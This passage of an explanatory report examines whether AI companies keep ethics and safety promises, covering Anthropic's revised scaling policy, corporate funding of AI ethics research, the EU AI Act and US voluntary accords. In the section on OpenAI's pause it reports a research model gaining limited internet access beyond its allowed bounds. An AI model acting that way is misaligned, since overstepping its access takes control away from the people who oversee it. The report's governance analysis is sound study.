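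Keeping that promise could have required Anthropic to pause while its competitors continued. Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for changing it. First, its tests often couldn't show whether a model had passed a danger threshold. For example, its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, which didn't prove they were dangerous but kept the company from claiming they were safe. Second, the American government had turned towards competitiveness and economic growth, so the company could expect little help from regulation. Third, the strongest safeguards might be impossible for any company to build alone. The research organisation RAND describes one standard, meant to keep the most capable state hackers from stealing a model, as "currently not possible".

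The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends to the whole industry. In the 8 July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following [the recommendations] unilaterally". It argues that if one careful company stopped, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. It adds that this situation has not yet arisen. Anthropic therefore withdrew the promise before it had to either pause or break it.

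People disagree about whether Anthropic ever promised to pause. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, point to an escape clause in a footnote. In 2023 the clause applied only to an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless competitor about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version of the policy, from October 2024, let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of its danger thresholds without equivalent protections. In practice that condition would have been much easier to meet. Much of the retreat therefore happened in 2024, and the 2026 revision made it obvious.

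Williams and Freund say that Anthropic nevertheless let people believe the commitment was binding. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writes that many close observers think the company broke its word, and that some now regard all such commitments as worthless. That last view goes too far, because Anthropic has kept the safeguards it introduced in May 2025, including filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons, and says the original policy led it to develop them. The claim is self-serving but plausible, since the policy barred Anthropic from releasing certain models without the safeguards.

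Williams and Freund disliked the revision at first but later changed their minds. They argue that a company that has promised to pause but doesn't intend to has an incentive to play down the danger, because admitting it would mean stopping. Under the new policy, Anthropic must instead publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months and explain why it is going ahead. It also publishes safety goals and grades its own progress towards them.

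Losing the promise still matters, because releasing a dangerous model in breach of a famous promise would have caused a scandal and perhaps brought in regulators. A company that publishes a report admitting the danger and defending the release will probably face much less trouble. Williams and Freund also argue that if the problem is that no company can realistically stop alone, Anthropic should be lobbying harder for rules that bind everyone.

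Anthropic's staff can anonymously report violations of the policy, and an outside reviewer checks once a year whether the company followed its main procedures. But both checks apply only to the current version of the policy, which Anthropic can still rewrite alone, as it could in 2025.

### OpenAI's eleven-day pause

OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models on 20 September 2026 because a research model had gained limited access to the internet, and resumed on 1 October, according to its own account, *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). FORSMILE's *今週のAIニュース9選* (2026), a Japanese roundup of weekly AI news, notes that OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman mentioned the stoppage again on 30 November, when they proposed limits on how capable AI should become.

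OpenAI lost eleven days of work on its strongest models to the pause while its competitors carried on. That loss was real, but small compared with the open-ended pause that Anthropic had once promised. OpenAI paused alone in September, even though earlier in the year it had endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development only if the other leading companies, including those in China, stopped too under terms that everyone could verify.

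It is harder to say which promise OpenAI was keeping. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI's published safety framework lets it adjust its requirements to what competitors do, and its leaders can override the group that advises them on safety. No outside body could have ordered the pause or checked that training had stopped. The episode shows that a company will sometimes interrupt valuable work for safety, but it is weak evidence that promises make companies do so. OpenAI may simply have judged it too risky to continue before it knew how the model had got out.

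OpenAI says it now trains its most advanced models without live internet access, and that a central system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. These changes make another pause easier to carry out, but OpenAI still decides whether to order one.

### Why broken promises make more news

Journalists can report a broken promise by comparing two versions of a document. A kept promise is harder to report because it often means that a company didn't sign a contract or release a product, and the interviews with ethics teams showed that companies rarely discuss such decisions.

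Selective reporting can greatly distort readers' impression of how often companies break their promises. Suppose companies make 100 promises and keep 80. Journalists report half of the 20 broken promises but only one in 20 of the kept ones. Readers then see ten stories about broken promises and four about kept ones. They might easily conclude that companies break about 70% of their promises, when the true figure is 20%.

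For example, Axios's article on the safety index put the retreat from pledges in its headline. Further down, it reported that Meta had moved up and that more than half of the companies had answered the institute's survey, which they had once shown little interest in. Anthropic's refusal to change its military terms got plenty of attention, but mainly because the government retaliated and the company sued. If the Pentagon had quietly bought a different model, far fewer people would know that Anthropic had kept its word.

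Other biases make companies look more reliable than they are. Companies publicise their own good conduct, as OpenAI did with its pause, and journalists miss promises that companies break in private. A company that neglects the security of its model weights, for instance, may look no different from a careful one until somebody steals them. News stories are therefore a poor basis for estimating how often companies keep their word. Wang and colleagues avoided much of this problem by starting with a fixed list of promises and looking for evidence on each, whether or not it was newsworthy.

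### What helps a promise last

A precise promise is easier to defend. Anthropic's military terms named two uses, so everyone could see what the company would be giving up if it accepted Hegseth's demand. Its pause commitment, by contrast, depended on danger thresholds that the company found ambiguous. Wang and colleagues likewise recommend that governments ask for specific goals and say in advance what evidence would show that a company had met them. But Google's list was about as specific as Anthropic's terms, and Google removed it anyway. Precision makes a retreat easier to see, but may do little else if the company is willing to retreat in public.

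Outside checks were weak or missing in all of these cases, so the cases can't show how well such checks work. There will soon be more evidence. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported that the White House has told leading AI developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December, under an accord that companies signed in September 2026. In *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, warned that outside evaluators can find faults but "can't change companies' behavior" by themselves. She wants companies to have a duty to fix what the evaluators find. An auditor would also need some power over changes to the promise, because otherwise a company that expects to fail can lower the standard first.

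Pressure from staff led Google to make its promise but couldn't stop the company from abandoning it. Staff at other companies may have little protection if they object, and those who can't speak freely are unlikely to make a company keep a promise that its executives want to drop. The Future of Life Institute graded nine companies and found that only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a policy for protecting whistleblowers. It also criticised Meta for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement.

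The type of loss also seems to matter. A company that refuses a customer loses that customer's business and perhaps some others'. If it stops developing its models, it may lose its place among the leading companies, and the loss grows with every advance its competitors make. This may explain why all four companies weakened the pause pledges that the experts examined, while Anthropic accepted a possible loss of billions over two contract clauses. A pause commitment would probably be easier to keep if it bound competitors too.

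These explanations rest on a few prominent cases, and several differences between those cases could each explain the outcomes. Anthropic's military terms were more precise than its pause commitment, but they also did not affect its research, so nobody can tell which difference mattered more. To separate the two, researchers would have to follow many promises from the day companies made them, recording each revision and what the company would have given up at the time by keeping its promise.

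## Does company funding shape research on AI ethics?

AI companies help fund the universities whose researchers do much of the checking of those companies' promises. In *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Abdalla and Abdalla (2020) compared this arrangement with the tobacco industry's funding of medical research. They argued that company money distorts academic work on AI ethics, whether or not anyone intends it to.

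### The comparison with tobacco

In 1954 American tobacco companies faced growing evidence that smoking causes lung cancer. They took out full-page advertisements in more than 400 newspapers, promising to cooperate with people who protect public health. They also set up a research council, which by 1986 had spent over $130 million and funded nearly 2,600 scientific papers. Much of this research was good. But the people who chose the projects, often lawyers, turned down proposals that acknowledged the dangers of smoking, and most of the money went to subjects other than tobacco's effects on health, such as whether keeping pet birds causes lung cancer.

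A funder can therefore mislead the public without falsifying anything, by paying for honest research on the questions it prefers. Abdalla and Abdalla see a similar sequence in the technology industry, where bad publicity in the late 2010s led companies to promise responsible development and then to fund research on ethics.

The brothers also say where their comparison with tobacco companies fails. Lawsuits forced the tobacco companies to release internal documents, but nothing similar had happened to technology companies, so the brothers can't show what the technology companies intended. Most people also think technology has done more good than harm, and it is much harder to prove that a recommendation algorithm damages democracy than that smoking kills. The brothers chose tobacco partly for the "negative gut reaction" it provokes, because academics who read early drafts couldn't see how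 funding might influence them. That reaction may persuade readers to look for bias, but it isn't evidence that bias exists.

### How many professors have taken company money

Abdalla and Abdalla looked up every tenure-track research professor of computer science at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto. They used professors' websites and CVs to find who had received a grant or award from any of 14 technology companies. They also made a wider count, which included professors who had ever worked for one of the companies, even as an intern, or whose graduate studies one of them had helped fund. Professors counted as working on ethics if they had published at least one paper on the ethics or social effects of AI between January 2015 and April 2020.

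| Group | Professors | Direct company funding, where known | Any financial tie, where known |
|---|---|---|---|
| All computer science | 267 | 77 of 149 (52%) | 125 of 148 (84%) |
| Working on AI | 135 | 48 of 83 (58%) | 75 of 85 (88%) |
| At least one paper on AI ethics | 49 | 19 of 33 (58%) | 32 of 33 (97%) |

The brothers conclude that a majority of AI ethics faculty look to these companies for money. But they couldn't classify 16 of the 49 professors, so the true share could be anywhere from 39%, if none of the 16 had company funding, to 71%, if all of them did.

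The share is also 58% among professors who work on AI in general. The count is therefore evidence that companies fund people who study AI, but not that they favour those who write about ethics. It also excludes philosophers, lawyers and sociologists but includes a machine learning professor who once co-wrote a paper on fairness. The 97% is even harder to interpret, because a summer internship twenty years ago is enough to be counted. By that standard, it would include Mohamed Abdalla, who discloses that he was once an intern at Google.

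The brothers also searched *Nature* and *Science* for commentaries on the social effects of AI. Ten of the 17 they found had at least one author with a past or present financial tie to the companies. The sample is small, but legislators are more likely to read these journals than the proceedings of a computing conference.

### An audit that the company paid for

The ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT) is the leading academic meeting on the harms of algorithms. Google sponsored it in each of its first three years, and Microsoft and Facebook in two of the three. Charitable foundations such as Ford and MacArthur also sponsored it. *Confronting Power and Corporate Capture at the FAccT Conference* (Young, Katell and Krafft, 2022) reports that at least nine members of the conference's steering committee worked for technology companies, including Google, IBM, Microsoft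 and Sony.

Their main example is a paper from the 2021 conference about Pymetrics, a company whose software scores job applicants by how closely their test results resemble those of an employer's successful staff. Researchers at Northeastern University checked the software against the "four-fifths" guideline in American employment law and found that it passed. Under this guideline, an employer that selects 50 of every 100 male applicants, for example, should select at least 40 of every 100 women.

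Pymetrics had paid the university and set the scope of the audit, and four of the paper's eight authors worked for the company, including its chief executive. The paper disclosed all this and stated that the company had not altered the audit's methods or results. Young and colleagues object that the researchers accepted the company's definition of fairness, which left out larger questions about employers' power over applicants. They also think the paper would probably never have appeared if the software had failed the audit. This is a reasonable guess, since a company is unlikely to put its name to a paper that condemns its product.

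Pymetrics advertised its software as "independently audited". Young and colleagues blame the conference for lending its prestige to the audit, but the company web page they cite dates from May 2020, so Pymetrics was evidently using the audit in its marketing before the 2021 conference published it.

One paper can't show how common such arrangements are. *Four Years of FAccT* (2022) surveyed people involved in the conference, and one participant wrote that "some questions are not asked or are difficult to ask within industrial research". Another feared that companies would adopt parts of the field's work in ways that barely help the people affected. Greene and colleagues had much the same worry about their own criticisms.

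### What researchers and companies write about

If company money shapes research, it should show in what researchers write. In *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2021) studied machine learning as a whole, of which work on ethics is a small part. They analysed 100 of the most cited papers from two leading conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. Six researchers labelled more than 3,500 sentences by the values each one promoted. Two people independently labelled 40% of the papers and agreed on 87% of their decisions about individual values.

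Birhane and colleagues examined 100 papers and found that 96% stated performance as a value, 89% the ability to generalise and 84% efficiency. None mentioned justice or autonomy. Sixty-eight didn't connect the work to any need in society, and only two mentioned that it might do harm. Over the decade studied, the share of papers with an author from a company rose from 24% to 55%. The share with any corporate tie, including company funding, rose from 45% to 79%.

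"The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research" describes the growth of company ties as consistent with values that concentrate power, but leaves it to others to claim that the ties caused those values. The paper's own figures suggest caution about that claim. In 2008 and 2009, 55% of the papers studied had no corporate tie, and almost none of these independent papers mentioned harm, since only two of all 100 papers in the study did. Machine learning researchers were ignoring the harms of their work before companies became so prominent in the field.

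Some companies also study the ethics of AI themselves, but *The Narrow Depth and Breadth of Corporate Responsible AI Research* (2024) found that most AI companies do little or none of this research.

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports that 4% of corporate papers on generative AI dealt with high-risk areas or with what happens after a system's release, compared with 6% of academic papers. Six corporate papers and 16 academic ones addressed effects on behaviour, and none of them covered addiction. The difference is in the direction critics would expect, but universities also published little on these topics.

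### Newer counts, and ties that nobody disclosed

Company involvement has continued to grow. Bosten and Kleinberg (2025), in *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*, examined 58,687 papers on natural language processing, the field behind chatbots. About 28% had at least one author from a company. The share stayed below a quarter from 2002 to 2018 and exceeded a third in 2024. Company-funded work is also cited more. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) covers about 49,800 papers from ten AI conferences. Between 2018 and 2022, 12% of papers with industry funding were highly cited, compared with 4% of those with other funding and 2% of those with none. Companies may improve the research they fund, or they may pick researchers whom others would have cited anyway.

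These counts rely on what authors report, and authors leave a lot out. The most careful study of such omissions concerns research on social media. In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) examined 295 papers in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals, searching public records for recent funding from, employment by or collaboration with Meta, Google, Microsoft or X. They found such ties for 49% of the papers, but readers could have learned of a tie from only 20% of them. Of the 227 papers whose authors declared no competing interests, 42% had ties that fell within the journal's disclosure period.

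Even these searches missed most of this funding. Bak-Coleman and colleagues checked the CVs of academics who had edited the papers and found that public records showed only 14% of the years in which a company had funded them. But their definition of a tie is broad enough to include writing a paper with a Google employee, which may bring the academic no money and involve a subject of no commercial interest.

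Undisclosed company ties are also found in the debate about AI law. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) describes a policy article in which 17 authors asked for more evidence before governments pass far-reaching rules. Five of them, including Meta's vice president of AI research and several founders of AI companies, had company affiliations that the article didn't disclose. Their argument may be right, but a legislator would want to know that some of them could lose money from regulation.

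### Why a tie is not yet a bias

A company's funding may change what a researcher studies, or the company may have chosen someone whose interests already suited it. Suppose a company gives grants to 40 of 100 researchers in AI ethics. For each possibility, the table shows the share of their papers about whether a product should exist.

| Explanation | Grant winners, before | Grant winners, after | Others, before | Others, after |
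|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company chose people with other interests | 20% | 20% | 40% | 40% |
| The grants changed what people study | 40% | 20% | 40% | 40% |

A study that looks only at the years after the grants will find 20% against 40% in both cases. To tell the explanations apart, it has to follow researchers from before they received a grant and compare them with similar people who did not get one. Ideally, the comparison group would be applicants who narrowly missed a grant, since they also wanted the money and were probably about as good.

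Bosten and Kleinberg propose that future research compare authors' work before and after they join a company. They haven't made this comparison themselves, and neither have Abdalla and Abdalla or Bak-Coleman and colleagues. Bak-Coleman and colleagues come closest to finding an effect on topics. They found that company ties were unusually common among papers on why people share false news, which direct attention to users, and unusually rare among papers on the dynamics of the platforms. They say they can't tell whether ties change researchers' priorities or whether companies support researchers whose priorities already suit them.

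A company can still change a field by choosing whom to fund, even if the grants change no one's views. Suppose each of the 100 researchers wrote five papers a year before the grants, and the company chose people who wrote less often about whether a product should exist. The future winners wrote 200 papers, 40 of them on that question, and the others wrote 300, including 120 on it. The question was therefore the subject of 160 out of 500 papers, or 32%. If the grants let the winners hire assistants and double their output, the total becomes 200 out of 700, or about 29%. The company has made an awkward question less prominent, although each researcher is as independent as before and the field now publishes more papers on it.

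Company funding may already shape social media research. Bak-Coleman and colleagues found that the 10% of authors with the most company support accounted for 79% of all the years of funding and collaboration they counted. Authors with six or more papers in the leading journals almost always had a tie to a company. These authors also review other people's work, so their interests may influence what independent researchers can publish.

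Medicine gives a reason to expect bias as well as selection. Bosten and Kleinberg cite reviews in which studies funded by drug companies tended to favour the companies' products. In an analysis of nutrition research they also cite, the odds of a favourable rather than an unfavourable conclusion were about seven times higher when industry had fully funded the study. Researchers can compare two trials of the same drug and see which result favours the manufacturer, but a paper on what fairness means has no such result. Bias in AI ethics would therefore mostly affect which questions people ask, and that is much harder to measure.

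Companies themselves treat funding as a sign of bias when it suits them. After the Campaign for Accountability, an advocacy group, criticised Google's payments to academics, Google pointed out that the group took money from Oracle, a competitor. If corporate funding is a fair reason to distrust the group's research, it is also a fair reason to question research that Google funds.

### What company money makes possible

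Some research requires a company's help. Pymetrics let the Northeastern team examine its source code, which no outsider could otherwise have seen. Abdalla and Abdalla concede that critical work is nearly impossible without access to systems that companies protect as trade secrets. They want laws that would open these systems to independent academics. Until such laws exist, researchers may have to accept a conflict of interest or give up the study.

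Google defends its funding on the grounds that it doesn't tell researchers what to do. In *Big Tech bankrolling AI ethics research and events seems very familiar* (2021), a spokesperson told The Register that the company had made more than 6,500 research grants in 15 years and that several of its programmes give "unrestricted funding". This answers the charge that Google dictates conclusions, but Google still chooses who gets the grants, and a professor who hopes for another one may still be cautious.

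People with company ties have also published work damaging to companies. Timnit Gebru was employed by Google when she co-wrote the paper that led to her departure. Several critics of company funding have had ties too: besides Mohamed Abdalla's time at Google, Meg Young had been an intern at Microsoft Research, and Jevin West, one of Bak-Coleman's co-authors, was named on a Meta grant but received no money from it. These cases show that taking company money doesn't always keep researchers quiet. They can't show how many people dropped an awkward subject, because there is no record of the papers they didn't write.

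Reviewers disagreed about the tobacco comparison. Mohamed Abdalla told The Register that every reviewer at FAccT had given the paper the lowest possible score, while two of three reviewers at the conference that accepted it gave it the highest. He thought some academics might be wary of agreeing with it in public. But FAccT published the attack on its sponsors by Young and colleagues a year later, so company sponsorship hadn't stopped it from publishing this kind of criticism.

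### A view from philosophy

In 2026, five scholars of ethics, law and politics published *When There's no Fun in Funding* on Daily Nous, a news site for philosophers. Herzog, Hoijtink and colleagues distinguish ethics washing from the "steering" of research fields, in which academics adopt a funder's questions in place of their own. For example, a company might fund a professorship because it expects a controversy, and applicants would have no way of knowing that. Or it might support an ethics group for years while the group gradually neglects the most sensitive subjects. Ochigame's account of the MIT Media Lab is unusual because he could see some of the funders' discussions, which most researchers never see.

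Publicly funded projects can also ignore ethicists. In a case that Herzog and colleagues base on real events, a law professor refuses to advise a surveillance project because she thinks it violates human rights. She later discovers that the applicants named her as their ethics adviser anyway and won the grant. She complains to the funding agency but gets no reply. In a comment below the essay, the philosopher Paula Boddington describes a job on an EU-funded genomics project almost twenty years earlier. She says the project had included ethics to improve its chances of funding, and she had to invent things to do for three years. Replacing company grants with public ones would remove a commercial interest but wouldn't ensure that anyone listens to the ethicist.

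Herzog and colleagues doubt that university managers, who have little reason to turn down income, will act. They also expect dependence on outside money to become more worrying as governments cut research budgets. They want academics to agree among themselves which collaborations to refuse, which would answer the common excuse that if one ethicist declines, a less scrupulous one will accept. Agreement won't be easy, because computer scientists have worked with the military for decades and many scholars in the humanities would refuse to. A shared rule would also help the law professor more than it would help a field that companies are steering. Each grant in such a field may look acceptable, and people can see which questions went unfunded only by looking at hundreds of grants together.

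## Have ethics statements delayed law or prepared it?

Critics worry about who funds research on AI ethics partly because lawmakers take advice from the researchers. There are two rival accounts of how ethics statements have affected law. The displacement hypothesis is that these statements and other voluntary commitments take the place of law. If so, we would expect lawmakers to do nothing after companies make their promises, or to pass weaker rules than they otherwise would have. The preparation hypothesis is that the statements serve as a first draft of law, so we would expect their principles to reappear later as legal duties, with penalties for breaking them.

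The same ethics statement could both delay a law and prepare it, for example by holding it up for three years and then supplying its wording. Defenders would call the borrowed wording preparation, while critics who fear weaker laws would say that companies had written their own rules. One way to judge is to check whether the law requires more than companies had already offered.

### The European expert group and its red lines

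The European Commission appointed its expert group on AI in June 2018 and asked it to write ethics guidelines and then recommend policy, including regulation. Metzinger's slides, *AI at the service of society* (2019), list 23 members from companies, 19 from universities and 10 from civil society. In *No red lines*, Klöver and Fanta count 26 industry representatives, half the group, because they include lobbying associations.

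Metzinger and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online fashion retailer Zalando, drafted the red lines. After several workshops they proposed to rule out research on autonomous weapons, the scoring of citizens, automatic identification by facial recognition, and AI systems that operate in disguise. Industry representatives then pushed to delete the term "red lines". The final text contained neither "red lines" nor "non-negotiable" and referred instead to "concerns" and "tensions". Whittlestone and colleagues recommend looking for tensions to make principles practical, but here the word "tensions" replaced a prohibition. Metzinger objected in his slides that sometimes no ethically acceptable trade-off exists.

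Metzinger's account of the deletion is credible. Ursula Pachl, a consumer advocate in the group, also told Klöver and Fanta that the head of Digitaleurope, a lobbying association for technology companies, had made sure the term disappeared. The head of Digitaleurope declined to comment. Haggstrom (2019), in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, shares Metzinger's disappointment, but he is not an independent witness, because he had worked with Metzinger on passages that the group left out.

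Industry wasn't behind every deletion. Klöver and Fanta report that a section on long-term risks, such as AI systems becoming conscious or escaping control, was removed after two academics, Virginia Dignum and Luciano Floridi, threatened to withdraw if it stayed in.

Metzinger defines ethics washing as cultivating ethical debates to delay, avoid or replace regulation. The best evidence of actual delay is that the EU's expert group on AI paused its discussion of laws in November 2018 because it feared its ethics guidelines would be late. The discussion was still on hold when the guidelines appeared in April 2019. Klöver and Fanta point out that this suited Digitaleurope, which saw little need for stricter laws. The documented delay is therefore about five months, and it may not have postponed any law, since the group delivered its policy recommendations in June, as the Commission had asked.

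In an op-ed reproduced in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, Metzinger called the guidelines "deliberately vague" but also the best in the world on the subject. He expected that only the next Commission could draw convincing red lines.

### From guideline to article

In February 2020, the next Commission, under Ursula von der Leyen, published a White Paper setting out options for legislation. In *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*, published in Tagesspiegel Background, Metzinger and his colleague Mark Coeckelbergh complained that the Commission had not waited for the group's final results, and said the group's few ethicists had been "nothing but a fig leaf". Yet they praised the plan to check high-risk systems before companies could sell them in Europe. That plan became a central part of the AI Act, which the Commission proposed in April 2021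 and the EU adopted in June 2024.

Human oversight is one principle that went from the guidelines into law. It was the first of the seven requirements in the 2019 guidelines, and the checklist at the end included a question on whether developers had provided a stop button or a procedure for safely aborting an operation. The White Paper called for the "ability to intervene in real time". Under Article 14 of the Act, the people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to ignore or override its output, and to halt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure. A bank's loan officer, for example, must be able to approve an applicant the program has flagged. A company that supplies a system without these features risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

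In the memorandum accompanying its 2021 proposal, the Commission traced the requirements for high-risk systems to the expert group's guidelines, which more than 350 organisations had tried out. This is strong evidence that the guidelines supplied material for the law, but weaker evidence that the law needed them. The EU already had a legal model in its 2016 data protection regulation, which gives people a right to human intervention in some fully automated decisions.

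The four proposed red lines fared less evenly.

| Red line proposed in the expert group | Treatment in the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Scoring citizens | Banned where the score leads to unjustified treatment, or to bad treatment in an unrelated setting |
| Identifying people by facial recognition | Live use by police in public places banned, with exceptions such as searches for missing people; most other uses allowed under strict rules |
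| AI systems that operate in disguise | Allowed, but people must learn that they are dealing with AI unless this is obvious |
| Research on autonomous weapons | Not covered, because the Act excludes military systems |

The group soon restored the ban on scoring citizens that it had deleted. The April 2019 guidelines listed scoring only as a "critical concern", but two months later the same group, with the same share of industry members, recommended banning the scoring of individuals on a mass scale. The White Paper concentrated on requirements for high-risk uses. The 2021 proposal banned social scoring by public authorities, and the final Act extended the ban to companies. The ban has applied since February 2025.

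This history counts against the idea that industry permanently removed the red lines. But the strictest ban was on a practice that Europeans associated with the Chinese government and that few European companies were selling. Lawmakers were less strict about facial recognition, which has a large market, and none of the four proposals led to limits on weapons. Metzinger and Coeckelbergh had noticed that the White Paper left out weapons, and they suspected the arms industry of intervening but offered no evidence.

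The Act's duties for high-risk systems are much more demanding than the guidelines were, and companies have resisted them. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, asked the Commission to suspend parts of the Act for two years. Airbus had also been a member of the expert group.

They got part of what they wanted. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) identifies the amending law as Regulation 2026/1744 of 8 July. It took effect on 27 July, and Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) describes it as the first formal set of amendments to the Act. The duties for credit scoring and similar uses were due to apply on 2 August 2026 but will now apply 16 months later.

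Other parts of the Act have become stronger. The same amendments ban some additional uses of AI and give the Commission's AI Office a larger role in enforcement, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). National authorities gained their enforcement powers on 2 August, though Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) notes that enforcement depends in practice on each country setting up its authority.

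The postponement is weaker evidence for the displacement hypothesis than it might seem. Lawmakers justified it by citing missing technical standards and the burden on business, not by arguing that voluntary ethics had made the duties unnecessary. Companies may well have weakened the law, but by 2026 they were mostly using economic arguments to do it.

### America's promises, before and after an executive order

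The companies that made promises to the White House in July 2023 said the promises would last until "regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". Tech Policy Press' *How tech companies can make recent AI commitments count* quoted this clause and warned that American legislation might be a long time coming. Congress has still not passed any such regulations, so by their own terms the promises should still apply.

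Some observers expected ethics statements to have legal effects even without a new law. Tech Policy Press' *Three reasons the White House AI commitments are a game changer* argued that companies would produce extensive records as they tested their models and reported the results, and that the Federal Trade Commission, which protects American consumers, could use these records as evidence.

One of the companies' promises briefly became a legal duty. In October 2023, only three months after the promise, President Biden signed an executive order that required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. This is what the preparation hypothesis predicts. But a president can cancel an executive order without Congress, and President Trump cancelled this one on 20 January 2025, the day he took office. The rule ended because of an election, and there is no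 sign that the companies' promises contributed.

The Trump administration then returned to voluntary arrangements. An executive order of 2 June 2026 led to a voluntary framework for government reviews of the most advanced AI systems, but the administration kept it confidential. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), AI policy advocates asked the president to publish it. Without the text, outsiders could not compare the framework with the order Trump had cancelled.

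On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, also called the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Amazon and Microsoft, which had both made promises in 2023, were not among them. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes the four "layers" that each company agreed to:

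- internal controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, for example in cybersecurity and biosecurity;
- an internal team to make sure that the controls work and that somebody fixes any problems;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board to oversee the other three.

The accord had no deadlines until the White House announced some on 3 December. The six companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim to" have the board committee meet by the end of January to review compliance, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. The promises remain voluntary, and Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to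 ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

### The argument over the accord

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the accord's terms as press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves". Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, objects that companies can still define the scope and scale of their own oversight (*Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, Wheeler, 2026).

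The wording of the accord supports him. The outside auditor is supposed to judge whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", but the company decides what the controls are intended to do. Suppose a developer sets up a filter to block requests for help with ten known computer viruses, and the filter blocks all ten. An auditor could truthfully report that it works as intended, even if the model would help write an eleventh. To find that fault, the auditor would have to question the choice of control, which the accord doesn't clearly require.

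Wheeler had argued earlier in 2026, in *The empty national AI policy framework*, that the real issue is whether powerful companies or democratic institutions write the rules. He criticised Google and Meta, two of the signatories, even though both donate to his employer, the Brookings Institution, which says they don't influence its findings.

The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) is less hostile, arguing that the accord could succeed if binding enforcement or federal oversight supported it. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londoño, 2026) is more favourable, calling the accord "in many ways a positive step" towards a standard for self-regulation, though it says other questions remain open. Londoño writes for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that generally prefers voluntary arrangements to federal rules. The accord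 does improve on the promises of 2023 in one respect, because no one had arranged for outsiders to check whether companies kept the earlier promises.

It is harder to say whether the accord displaced a law. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes it as a stopgap for federal legislation, which Trump opposes and on which Congress is deadlocked. House Speaker Mike Johnson said technology had made an earlier House task force's proposals obsolete. If no federal law was likely in September 2026, the accord had little to displace, but it could still displace laws later. Members of Congress have already tried to stop states from regulating AI. If they succeed by arguing that the accord makes state laws unnecessary, that will be a clear example of displacement.

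Mark Zuckerberg of Meta told reporters that the accord was "a start". It would prepare the way for law only if lawmakers made at least one of its four layers a legal duty. The outside audit is an obvious candidate because it already has a date and would need only a regulator to set its scope and a penalty for refusing it.

### When companies ask for law

Signing a voluntary accord evidently didn't stop Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, from calling for binding law two months later. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he proposed legislation that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the leading companies and let the government block risky training. Companies would also have to wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

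David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, dismissed the plan as "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). He suspects a company of using law to help itself, whereas Wagner and Ochigame suspected companies of using ethics to avoid law. A company facing both criticisms can't clear itself of suspicion by supporting or opposing regulation.

Sacks's suspicion has some basis, since big companies can afford to comply more easily than small rivals. But parts of the plan would hurt Anthropic. A waiting period would mostly slow the companies with the strongest models, and the power to block training would apply to Anthropic too. The details of a bill would be better evidence of capture than Amodei's motives. The charge would be hard to sustain if the bill exempted small developers and let the government stop the largest ones, but stronger if every developer had to pay for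 tests that only a few companies could afford.

### Why two histories can't settle it

The EU and the United States both had ethics statements and voluntary commitments, but only the EU passed a general law on AI. So statements don't always prevent law or lead to it. Nobody knows what either legislature would have done without them. If the EU had never written guidelines, it might have passed its Act two years sooner, or passed a worse one. The EU and the United States also differ in many other ways that affect legislation, including their party politics and earlier data protection laws.

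More cases would help, but counting them could mislead, because companies are most likely to make promises where a law is already likely to pass. Suppose 40 American states consider the same bill. In 20 of them it has a 70% chance of passing, so companies publish a promise, which lowers the chance to 50%. In the other 20 the chance is only 30%, and companies publish nothing. On average, ten of the first 20 states pass the bill, instead of the 14 that would have done so without the promises, and six of the other 20 pass it. A researcher who compared the two groups would find more laws where companies had made promises and might conclude that promises prepare law, even though they had prevented four laws.

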